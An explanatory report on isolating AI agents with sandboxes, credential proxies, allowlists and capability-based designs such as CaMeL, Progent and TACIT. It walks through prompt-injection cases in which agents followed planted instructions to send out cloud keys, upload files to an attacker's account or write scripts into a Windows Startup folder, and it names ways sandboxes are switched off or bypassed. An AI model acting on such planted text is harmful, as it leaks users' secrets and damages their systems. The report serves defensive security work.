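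Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack that the other controls were unlikely to stop. In an internal exercise in February, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. One step told the agent to read a file of Amazon cloud keys and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Requiring a login wouldn't have helped, because an authorized employee had started the agent, and a reviewer comparing the action with the user's request would have found a match. Blocking access to the file or the outside address would have stopped the attack regardless of who gave the instructions.

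Isolation can also reduce how often people are asked for permission, because a tool can run commands inside fixed limits without asking. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped, but someone who gets about five requests instead of 30 may read them more carefully.

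### The mechanisms and what they trust

Most forms of isolation depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request that the kernel can deny.

The oldest method is to run the code under a separate user account with few rights. Ordinary file permissions then keep it out of other accounts' private files. The code can still use the network and read anything open to every account. OpenAI built the Windows sandbox for Codex on account identifiers and tokens that restrict writing, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*.

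Operating systems can also restrict a single program:

- Landlock, part of Linux, lets a program give up access to files for itself and every program it starts. It can add restrictions later but can't remove them.
- Seccomp, also part of Linux, limits which system calls a program can make.
- Bubblewrap, a Linux tool, starts a program with its own view of the file system and, if the developer wants, a network that leads nowhere.
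- Seatbelt, Apple's equivalent for macOS, enforces a profile of permitted operations.

Developers often combine isolation mechanisms. In *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, Willison (2025) found that Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access. Codex has since moved to bubblewrap with seccomp. The commands still run on the computer's own kernel, so they can observe its version and details of the processor and memory (Vaughan, 2026). More seriously, a flaw in the kernel could let them escape the sandbox.

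Containers, such as those Docker creates, have the same weakness. A container has its own files, process list and network connection, but it shares the host's kernel.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts another layer in between. It is an ordinary program that acts as a kernel for the sandboxed code, handling most system calls itself and making only a limited set of calls to the host. The developer now trusts gVisor and a much smaller part of the host's kernel. The extra layer slows down programs that make many system calls.

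A small virtual machine, such as one created by Amazon's Firecracker, has its own complete kernel. Code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that uses processor features to separate the virtual machine from the host.

WebAssembly, a compact instruction format first used in web browsers, isolates code by giving it its own block of memory and letting it call only the functions that the surrounding program provides. The developer has to trust the WebAssembly runtime and each of those functions.

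Start-up time is now a minor drawback of isolation. Claw Times, citing another site's analysis, gives start-up times of 90 to 150 milliseconds for small virtual machines from E2B and 25 milliseconds for a competitor, Blaxel. A model usually takes longer than that to write the code. A full virtual machine on a user's own computer is slower to start and hides the code from their company's security software. When businesses asked why their monitoring tools couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, Anthropic could offer them event logs to collect afterwards but not live monitoring.

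Claw Times calls local Docker unsuitable for untrusted code because containers share the host's kernel. That advice is sensible for a service that runs strangers' programs side by side. But the attackers who reached Sysdig's Langflow decoys copied environment variables and read configuration files, which doesn't require a kernel flaw. Keeping secrets out of a plain container would have thwarted them, whereas a virtual machine would not have protected company keys stored inside it.

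### Flowise and Python in WebAssembly

Flowise is a drag-and-drop tool for building agents. Its CSV Agent answers questions about a spreadsheet by having a model write Python. The agent ran that Python in Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, which does not necessarily sandbox the code.

The primary advisory for CVE-2026-70477 (GHSA-5xvg-pmgg-3mxr, reproduced in Corgea's *Flowise*) describes an attack on Flowise, which Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative tested in version 3.1.1. A chat message could cause the model to write a malicious script, which got past a denylist and ran in what the advisory calls an "unsandboxed" Pyodide environment, with the rights of the account running Flowise. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-70477* adds that the attacker didn't have to log in.

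Pyodide lets Python code run JavaScript. This is fairly safe in a browser, which restricts what any page's JavaScript can do. But Flowise ran Pyodide on a server, inside Node.js, where JavaScript can load modules that read files and start programs. Debian's *CVE-2026-69264* describes a related flaw that could be exploited by the same route. Someone with permission to edit an agent could plant code in a field for the spreadsheet, and any later visitor would trigger it. Flowise never applied its denylist to that field.

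WebAssembly kept the Python code in its own block of memory, but Flowise left open a bridge to everything outside it. Closing that bridge, or running the whole Node.js process in a container with no secrets, would have limited the damage when the denylist failed.

Flowise had an earlier warning in April, when GitHub's *Flowise* (2026) attributed another flaw in the same agent to a "lack of proper sandboxing" and listed 3.1.0 as the repaired version. The August flaw affected the release after 3.1.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 9.5, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) lists 3.1.3 as the fix.

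### What a sandbox has to specify

Whichever isolation mechanism a developer picks, someone still has to decide what the code can use inside it. Microsoft's AutoGen has an executor that runs code in a Docker container, and *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors.docker._docker_code_executor* shows what the executor lets the code use.

The executor gives the container read and write access to one folder on the host, by default a temporary one. A developer who names a home directory instead exposes everything in it. Code with write access can also escape isolation later by leaving a file that another program will run outside the sandbox. Claude Code and Codex therefore stop sandboxed commands from changing certain files in the project folder, such as the tools' own settings and the scripts Git runs automatically.

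AutoGen's executor sets no network limits, so the container gets Docker's default network, which allows outgoing connections. Code inside can send out anything it finds in the shared folder and may be able to contact the company's internal services.

It does better with environment variables. The executor passes none of the host's variables to the container, whereas AgentScope's Python helper copied them all.

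Each block of code has 60 seconds to run. There is no memory limit, so a runaway program could slow down or crash other software on the machine. The executor doesn't set a user account either, and with the default image the code runs as root inside the container.

The developer also has to decide what persists between blocks of code. AutoGen's container keeps running between them, and its files remain by default. This is convenient for one person's analysis, but sharing one executor among several users could let one user read another's files or leave something harmful for them. AgentScope had a bug of this kind in its scheduled sessions.

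Even one user's saved files can be a problem. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* explains that developers using the OpenAI Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, can save a workspace and start a new sandbox from it. An optional feature also writes lessons from past runs into files that later runs read. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in such a file loads again every time the agent starts.

### What products do by default

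The table shows what a user gets by default, according to Anthropic's documentation from October, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from May, and the Agents SDK and AutoGen sources above.

| Product | Isolation | Files | Outgoing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off; if the user turns it on, the next two columns apply | Reads almost the whole computer, writes to the project and a temporary folder | Asks about each new domain |
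| Codex on the user's computer | On | Writes only to the workspace | Off |
| Codex in the cloud | On, in OpenAI's containers | No access to the user's computer | Off while the agent works |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The developer chooses where commands run | The developer lists the starting files | Depends on the provider |
| AutoGen's Docker executor | On, in a container | Reads and writes one shared folder | On |

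Codex has the stricter defaults of the two coding agents. Even when Claude Code's sandbox is on, commands can read files of passwords and keys, because the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect. In the February exercise, a sandboxed command could therefore have read the Amazon keys, and the only obstacle would have been a question about an unfamiliar domain. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, so Claude Code's file tools and any MCP servers on the same computer run outside it.

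The name "sandbox" can mislead, too. OpenAI's *Sandbox clients* recommends Unix-local as a good default for development. Unix-local runs the agent's commands on the developer's own machine, and OpenAI advises switching to Docker or a hosted service for stronger isolation. OpenAI's launch example for the sandbox feature also used Unix-local, so a developer who copies the example into production has to remember to change it.

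### A sandbox with a door in it

Besides the flaw in its hotel-search filter, Semantic Kernel had another in which the sandbox worked properly. The framework's SessionsPythonPlugin sends Python code to Azure Container Apps, where it runs in an isolated cloud sandbox with its own file system. The agent stays on the host, where two helper functions move files in and out of the sandbox.

Microsoft found that its developers had accidentally marked the download helper, in the .NET version, as a tool for the model. The framework therefore included it in the list of tools it sent to the model, along with a parameter for where on the host to save the file. The function accepted any path. An attacker who could plant instructions in the agent's conversation could then proceed as follows:

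1. The model uses the code tool to create a malicious script inside the sandbox, where the script can do nothing to the host.
2. The model calls the download helper and names the host's Windows Startup folder as the destination.
3. The helper copies the script there with the agent's own rights.
4. Windows runs the script the next time someone signs in.

The host's own software moved the file across the container boundary at the model's request, so the attacker never had to break the container. The script wouldn't run this way on a server that nobody signs in to, but an attacker who can write files anywhere the agent can will often find another file that the machine will run.

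In both the .NET and Python versions, the upload helper accepted any file on the host. Planted text could therefore lead the agent to copy private keys into the sandbox, where the attacker's code could read them.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), dated February 6, lists a severity score of 9.9. The main fix removed the marker that made the download helper available to the model. Developers' own code can still call the helper, but it now resolves the full path and checks it against a list of permitted folders. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592* says uploads are now off by default and lists 1.71.0 for .NET and 1.39.3 for Python as the first safe versions. For people who couldn't upgrade immediately, NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* suggests a filter that checks the path before the download or upload function runs.

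Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code that could be exploited before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could include a command to run. A developer who opened a stranger's project to review it could have run the stranger's command outside any sandbox.

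The company says gVisor, seccomp and its hypervisors have been dependable, but the parts it built around them have failed. This suggests a developer should spend less time comparing kernels and more time listing every host function the model can call.

### Keys inside the sandbox

Many tasks need a password or key. An agent that publishes code may need a GitHub token, for example, and if the developer puts the token in the sandbox, hostile code can read it. The kernel and the hypervisor don't prevent this, because the code is only reading what the developer put in the sandbox.

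OpenAI's cloud version of Codex provides keys only during a setup phase, which has network access and installs whatever the project needs. The system removes the keys before the agent starts work. This is enough for a private package that the agent needs once, but not for a service it has to contact throughout the task.

For the latter, a developer can use a credential proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds the real key to outgoing requests. Claude Code can do this with placeholders:

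1. The user lists a key to protect and the hosts that may receive it.
2. Commands in the sandbox see a meaningless placeholder instead of the key.
3. A command includes the placeholder in a request.
4. The proxy replaces it with the real key if the request is going to an approved host.

Code that steals the placeholder gets nothing useful. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to replace the placeholder with the real value, which requires the user to turn on an experimental setting. On a Mac, the sandbox blocks a protected file entirely instead of showing a placeholder.

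A credential proxy prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. Hostile code can still send any request the proxy accepts, such as one that deletes records. The proxy for the web version of Claude Code reduces this danger by inspecting what the agent asks Git to do before attaching the GitHub token. For instance, it checks that the agent is sending changes only to the configured branch.

A sandbox usually still contains some secret. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells developers to keep their main key outside the sandbox, but the sandbox needs its own key to connect to OpenAI, and the agent's code can read that key. An attacker who steals it gains little, because it can only be used to connect environments.

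### The way out through the network

An agent with no network access can't send stolen data anywhere, but it also can't install packages or look up documentation. The usual compromise is an allowlist. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, and a proxy on the host connects it only to approved domains.

An attacker can still steal data through an approved domain. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine that could contact Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside report described an attack in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list.

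Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the virtual machine's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. A company can do this for its own service, but it is much harder for a site like GitHub, where anyone can open an account and receive files. Anthropic warns users that allowing such a broad domain can give attackers a way to steal data.

A program may also be able to get around Claude Code's allowlist by naming an approved host and reaching a different one. By default, the proxy relies on the host name that the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, also checks which program is making each connection. A rule could then let Git contact GitHub but block a script the model has just written from doing so, though the script might still be able to get Git to send the data.

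These gaps make a leak possible, but an allowlist still blocks the simplest attacks. In the February exercise, for example, the destination for the keys was an outside server that no sensible allowlist would include.

### Settings that switch isolation off

Most products provide a way to run commands outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, Claude can try it again outside. The user normally has to approve this, but a rule that already allows the command also approves running it without the sandbox. Someone who allowed `curl`, a program for sending web requests, to avoid repeated approval prompts may not realise that they also allowed it to run outside the sandbox. Codex has an option, nicknamed `--yolo`, that removes the sandbox and all approvals. In OpenClaw, tools that the operator marks as "elevated" skip the sandbox.

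Isolation can also disappear without anyone choosing to remove it. If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, by default it runs commands without one. Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors* describes a function that picks an executor for the developer. The function uses Docker if it can, and otherwise runs the code on the host with a warning.

People run commands outside sandboxes because the sandboxes get in the way of their work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that sandboxes poorly suited to the work contributed to 41 of its 290 reports. Some sandboxes blocked test suites or access to graphics processors. Repeated offers to run the failed command outside the sandbox led users to turn it off.

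Administrators can block most of the ways around the sandbox. Claude Code has settings that prevent it from retrying commands outside the sandbox and from starting without one. The first version of Cowork went further and ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so no program outside it could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic then moved the agent to the host and kept only code execution in the virtual machine. It considers the loss of security small, though the host now runs software that takes instructions from a model.

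### Work that needs the real machine

A public server rarely needs to let the agent's code access the host. The user supplies the files, and the server can create a new sandbox for each session and delete it afterwards.

A coding assistant is harder to isolate because the developer wants it to work on the real project with the real tools. Docker and most database clients don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. The user can let Docker commands run outside the sandbox, but those commands then have the user's full access. A sandboxed program that can reach Docker's control socket also effectively controls the host.

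Isolation also does not protect the files that an agent can still access. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 207 cases of actual or demonstrated harm and found that 42% involved files outside the project. A sandbox that confines writing to the project folder could have prevented much of the harm in those cases. In the rest, the agent damaged files inside the project, which it had good reason to be able to change.

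One remedy is to have the agent work on a disposable copy of the project, in a container or a cloud session, and let the developer merge the changes worth keeping. Git offers similar protection, but it doesn't track every file, and an agent with access to the project can delete the Git history.

The same paper presents a more thorough solution, a Linux file system called YoloFS. It sits between the agent and the real disk and changes three things:

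- It holds every change in a separate area until the user accepts it, so the original files stay as they were. The agent can't accept its own changes.
- It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files that command changed. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
- It asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file, since nobody can undo the reading of a secret. The question names the file, not just the command.

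Suppose an agent builds a project that contains a malicious package. The build command looks harmless, but the package tries to read the user's private key and change a startup file. YoloFS prompts the user for permission to read the key, and the user refuses. The change to the startup file goes into the holding area, where the agent can see and reverse it.

In tests of YoloFS, agents carried out 11 tasks with hidden, destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed in the holding area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed less input from the user with it. YoloFS added negligible work for the disk.

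These are good results for mistakes and damage to files, but YoloFS doesn't control the network or other services. An agent could still delete a remote database, and code that the user allows to read a secret could send it over the network. YoloFS also depends on someone reviewing the changes at the end. Seeing real effects instead of a puzzling command should make the review easier, but people who approve commands out of habit may accept a long list of changed files in the same way.

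## The case for giving the agent only explicit, narrow capabilities

By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer. Supporters of capabilities would instead start the agent with no rights and have the developer or user grant it each file, folder or service the task needs. The agent then couldn't read a key file that everyone forgot to protect, because nobody had granted it access.

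### Where the idea comes from

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described capabilities in 1966, for computers that many people used at once. In their design, each running computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a block of stored data, and recorded what the computation could do with it, such as read it but not change it. Programs referred to objects by their position in the list, so a program had no way to refer to an object that wasn't on it. A computation could also create a subordinate computation with an empty list and give it entries from its own list.

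In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* recommended that systems refuse access unless someone has granted it. It also adopted the principle of least privilege, which Seamons (2017) traces to a 1974 paper by Saltzer. Under this principle, an airline's booking clerk could make and cancel reservations but couldn't print the passenger list.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what can go wrong without capabilities. Around 1977, the computing company Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. To let the compiler record usage statistics, engineers gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also contained the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing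 information.

The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy argues that the code for writing the debugging output had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler a second source of authority, with no way to indicate which it was using. Checking the file's name wouldn't have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. With capabilities, the user would have passed the compiler a reference to an output file, and someone with no right to the billing file would have had no reference to it.

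Mark Miller later developed capabilities into a general theory of how to combine programs safely. In Miller's object-capability model, a capability is an ordinary reference inside a program, and code can use an object only if it created the object or received a reference to it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats one rule from this work as central for agents: a holder can pass on a weaker version of a capability but never a stronger one. For example, a program with full access to a folder could give a helper an object that only reads one file in it, and keep a switch to disable that object later.

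### Why a shell tool confuses the deputy

On most computers, a program opens a file by giving the operating system the file's name, and the system checks whether the account the program runs under has the necessary rights. This is called ambient authority because the rights come from the program's surroundings. The program doesn't have to specify which right it is using or for whom.

A shell tool is the extreme case because the model writes one string that can name any file, program or network address, and the command runs with all the rights of the account. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) compares coding agents with Hardy's compiler. A coding agent takes instructions both from the person who installed it and from whichever document or tool description it read last. Its shell commands, inherited passwords and network connections all draw on the same set of rights.

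*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the problem formally. Let Priv(X) be the set of pairs (o, r) for which X holds the right r over the object o. A program D is a confused deputy for a requester U if some pair (o, r) meets three conditions:

- (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the requester lacks the right.
- (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it.
- D exercises the right as a consequence of U's request.

A confused deputy is a program that can be led to use its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. At Tymshare, a user who had no right to write to the billing file could get the compiler to write to it. In the same way, the author of a web page can get an agent that reads the page to read the server's key file, which the author has no right to read. The browsing agent in AutoJack was a confused deputy of this kind.

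Combining a file's name with the right to use it removes the confusion in Hardy's case. A helper that accepts a file name opens the file with its own rights, so an attacker can name a file they have no right to open themselves. If the helper accepts only files that are already open, the attacker must use their own rights to open the file first.

An agent is harder to protect than a compiler because the model chooses which capability to use, and planted text can influence that choice. A programmer would have specified in code which capability the compiler should use. A model that can read the payroll file and send email might email the file at an attacker's request.

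*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this could happen with several agents. A user asks one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One of the messages asks for a payment, and the agent forwards the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment service accepts the order. Under the design in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture*, the finance agent would have only the rights that every party in the chain holds. The first agent could only read, so the finance agent couldn't pay.

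Developers can give the model so few capabilities that no combination of them does much harm, or they can put ordinary software between the model and its capabilities to control how it combines them.

### A spreadsheet agent with and without a shell

Suppose an accountant uploads a spreadsheet of sales figures to an agent on a company server and asks for a summary, but a hidden cell contains instructions planted by an attacker. In the worst case, the attacker completely controls what the model writes.

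One version of the agent has a shell that runs under the server's account. In the other, the framework starts a new process for each request and gives it the open spreadsheet to read, an empty folder to write in, and no keys or network connection. The process can run any Python the model writes within these limits, which a sandbox enforces.

| Attacker's aim | With a shell | With one file, one folder and no network |
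|---|---|---|
| Read data | Any file the account can read, including keys and other customers' data | The spreadsheet |
| Change or delete data | Any file the account can write | Files in the output folder |
| Send data out | To any address the server can reach | Only through the summary or the output files |
| Attack other systems | Databases and internal services | None directly |
| Remain after the task | Install a program that starts again later | Leave a harmful file for someone to open |
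| Mislead the accountant | Write a false summary | Write a false summary |
| Waste resources | Use up processor time, memory and disk space | The same, unless the developer sets limits |

In the narrow version, uploading the file both identifies it and gives the agent access to it, so the accountant doesn't have to write a policy. This version also needs no list of dangerous commands.

An attacker can still get data out through the summary, even though the process has no network connection. If the chat page loads images automatically, the attacker can have the model put sales figures in an image's web address, and the accountant's browser will send them when it fetches the image. Displaying the summary as plain text prevents this. The company should also treat the output files as untrusted, since the attacker may have written them.

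### Design patterns that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Many agents need more than one file. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns that apply this rule to different degrees:

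- **Action selector.** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- **Plan, then execute.** The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. The data can change what goes into a call but can't add a new one.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Other software or another model combines the answers.
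- **Dual model.** A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The planner refers to the results by placeholders, and ordinary software fills in the real values.
- **Code, then execute.** The planner writes a complete program that calls tools and quarantined models.
- **Context minimisation.** The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer, so a malicious prompt can't influence the final wording.

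Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several designs for an assistant that organises a user's files. With a shell, the assistant could in principle do every task, but any file it reads might lead it to run an attacker's code. A fixed plan that uses only the commands for finding and moving files is safer, though planted text could still make those commands move sensitive files to a public network drive. If a separate, isolated model reads each file and can return only a category, a malicious file can affect only how the assistant treats that file, but some tasks can't be divided this way. The researchers support their design patterns with ten such case studies, in which they reason about security but don't measure it.

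### CaMeL and the origin of each value

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts the code-then-execute pattern into practice and adds a record of where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on an extension of the system, explains how the parts fit together:

1. The planner, a privileged model, writes a program from the user's request. It never sees untrusted data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
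3. When the program has to extract something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable without showing it to the planner.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value to track its origin and permitted uses. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they describe data and don't open files.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policies written in Python, which can refuse the call because of its arguments' tags.

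The tags deal with a weakness of the dual-model pattern. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a meeting note, and an attacker has changed the address. The plan is still correct, but the report would go to the attacker. A CaMeL policy can block the call because the address came from an untrusted note.

A developer could similarly forbid shell commands that contain untrusted data, so the contents of a spreadsheet couldn't become part of a command. But CaMeL would have no control over what happened inside the shell after a permitted command started.

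*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly generated attacks. The attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, but agents using CaMeL completed only 27.5% of their tasks. With PromptArmor, another defence, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 90% of their tasks. The reported percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests there were about 40 test cases. If so, CaMeL stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. The difference in completed tasks is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

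Poor tool documentation may account for some of the lost tasks. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, and the tool descriptions in common benchmarks don't specify the output format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add this information to get reasonable results, and describes doing so as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. Better documentation doesn't help when the next step depends on what the agent reads, as when a user asks it to carry out the tasks in a colleague's email.

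### Progent's rules for each tool call

Progent, a system designed by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. For example, a rule might allow the agent to send messages to only one recipient. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

A model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to do what Alice's email says:

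1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. This widens the policy, so Progent requires approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The policy model limits posts to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically because it only removes rights.
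4. One of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call. If the policy model falls for the message and proposes such a rule, Progent again asks for approval.

Progent uses a solver, not a model, to decide whether a change widens the policy. A change is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every tool call that the new one allows, and an expansion otherwise. Progent translates both policies into logical formulas, and the solver checks, for each tool, whether the new policy allows any arguments that the old one doesn't. Between approvals, the agent's rights therefore cannot grow, whatever the policy model's input contains.

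Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. It fell from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Most of the remaining attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust stopped them all.

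In these tests Progent automatically approved every expansion, to represent a careless user, so the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to the 1.0%. That figure reflects the quality of the rules the model wrote. A fixed policy based only on the user's request had already reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so this review takes people much less work than approving each command.

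Progent assumes that the user is honest, but the operator of a public server can't. The operator can add permanent rules that apply to everyone. Shi and colleagues state that combining these with the rules for a task never allows more than the operator's rules alone. But in their published procedure, the task's rules decide any call that the operator's rules don't mention. The operator therefore has to forbid dangerous calls explicitly, and could overlook one, as with any denylist.

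Argument rules also work poorly when the argument is a shell command. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to an agent that writes free-form commands by breaking each command into parts and checking them against an allowlist based on the task. Task completion fell by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. A simplified defence based on CaMeL reduced task completion less but barely changed the attack success rate. Of the defences added, only a model trained to resist injection measurably improved security. Both systems had to be rebuilt for a setting that neither was designed for, so the result shows the difficulty of controlling a shell more than a defect in either design.

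### A language that tracks capabilities

A programming language can enforce capabilities before any code runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system built around Scala 3, whose compiler can record which capabilities each piece of code may use. The agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools one at a time. TACIT compiles these programs in a safe mode that rejects features that could hide a capability, and runs only those that pass.

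Code that needs files opens one folder for use within a limited block of the program. The compiler rejects code that uses the folder after the block ends, and the system refuses paths outside the folder while the program runs. Access to commands and network hosts works the same way, with allowlists.

TACIT also protects secret files that the agent needs to process by returning their contents in a sealed container called `Classified`. Code can transform the contents, but only with functions that hold no capabilities and so can't write to a file or contact a network. If the agent prints the container, the untrusted model receives asterisks, while the user sees the real text in a separate window. For work that needs a model, such as a summary, TACIT sends the contents to a trusted local model and seals the answer too.

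Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, using planted instructions, direct requests for secrets, and messages from a supposed administrator. With sealed containers, neither model leaked anything. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. MiniMax did not follow most of the planted instructions, but it revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 trials in which the user asked for them. The containers made the largest difference in those trials, which resemble an attack on a public server.

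The restrictions did little to reduce performance on ordinary tasks. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with normal tool calls, perhaps because the compiler's error messages helped them correct mistakes. On real software repair tasks, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

The protection covers only Scala code. If a program starts an external command, the compiler can't control what that command does, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox. Someone also has to mark the secret folders in advance. Code could still leak small amounts of information through timing, for instance by running longer when a secret has a certain value. The feature that tracks capabilities is experimental, and a compiler bug could break the guarantee.

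### A folder limit that didn't hold

A narrow capability limits an agent only if the software enforces it. Agno's PythonTools lets a developer set a base folder for the agent's files. Raza (2026), in *Agno's PythonTools*, reported that the tool joined the folder's path to a file name supplied by the model without checking that the result was still inside the folder. A name that contained steps up to a parent folder could therefore lead anywhere on the disk, so an attacker who influenced the name could read, write or run files outside the base folder. Raza reported the flaw on January 7, and the maintainers had fixed it by the public notice on January 27.

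The setting looked like a capability but only put text in front of a name. A developer can resolve the full path and check it, as Microsoft did in Semantic Kernel, but the operating system can do this more reliably. FreeBSD, for example, has a mode in which a process can no longer open files by name across the whole system and can work only through files and folders it already has open.

Even a correct path check would cover only the file names the model passes to the tool. PythonTools also runs Python that the model writes, and that code can open any file the account can read. The base folder limits such code only if a sandbox enforces it.

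### Permissions that survive an update

A permission granted to a tool can also remain in force after the tool's original code is replaced. In *Beyond Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Kan, Luo and colleagues tested what happens when a trusted tool changes. They wrote a harmless tool for tidying text and installed it in seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They then released an update that still tidied text but also either sent fake credentials to a test server, placed an order with a test service, or overwrote a research note.

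All seven frameworks ran the new code under the permissions given to the old tool. Across all the experiments, which also included other tools and models, the attack succeeded in 97.6% of tasks. The tool did its normal job in 95.9%, so a user would have had little reason to suspect it. The malicious code ran inside the tool, so the attack didn't need the model to follow any instructions. Attacks that instead put instructions in the updated tool's description succeeded only 20.2% of the time in the main comparison.

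The experiment doesn't show how often a default installation would fail. Kan and colleagues chose the permission settings, and their test software approved individual calls when a framework prompted for approval. They also added the code review that the first version had to pass, which the frameworks don't perform by default.

A scanner that used a language model to review updates rejected 98.3% of the readable malicious ones, but 85.0% of attacks with obfuscated code succeeded. Running updates in a monitored test environment exposed the malicious behaviour in all 30 audits of the main attacks, but it did not catch an update that detected the test environment and stayed inactive there.

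Kan and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact code and its dependencies, so that any change triggers a new review. They also recommend limiting what the code can do, which would have been more effective here because a tool that tidies text needs only the text. If the tool had run in a process without file or network access, the update couldn't have done any of the three things, even if every reviewer had missed it.

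### The cost in lost tasks

Experimental results differ on how often narrow grants stop agents from completing their tasks. TACIT and Progent had little effect on most tasks, while the agents with CaMeL in *The Devil is in the Context* failed nearly three-quarters of theirs. Progent barely reduced task completion on AgentDojo but reduced it severely in *INFUSE*. The main difference was the interface. AgentDojo's tools have separate fields for things like recipients and amounts, which rules can restrict precisely, whereas the shell commands in *INFUSE* can do almost anything.

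A developer can often avoid the loss by replacing the shell with a few specific tools. This suits a booking assistant or the spreadsheet agent better than a coding assistant, since programmers constantly need commands that nobody listed in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current models, and would rather build agents that do less.

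### Deciding what to grant

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees also depend on the rules being correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that each grant specify the resource, the operation, limits on values, an expiry date, whether the holder can pass it on, and any approval required. Specifying all of this is a lot of work for a task that takes two minutes.

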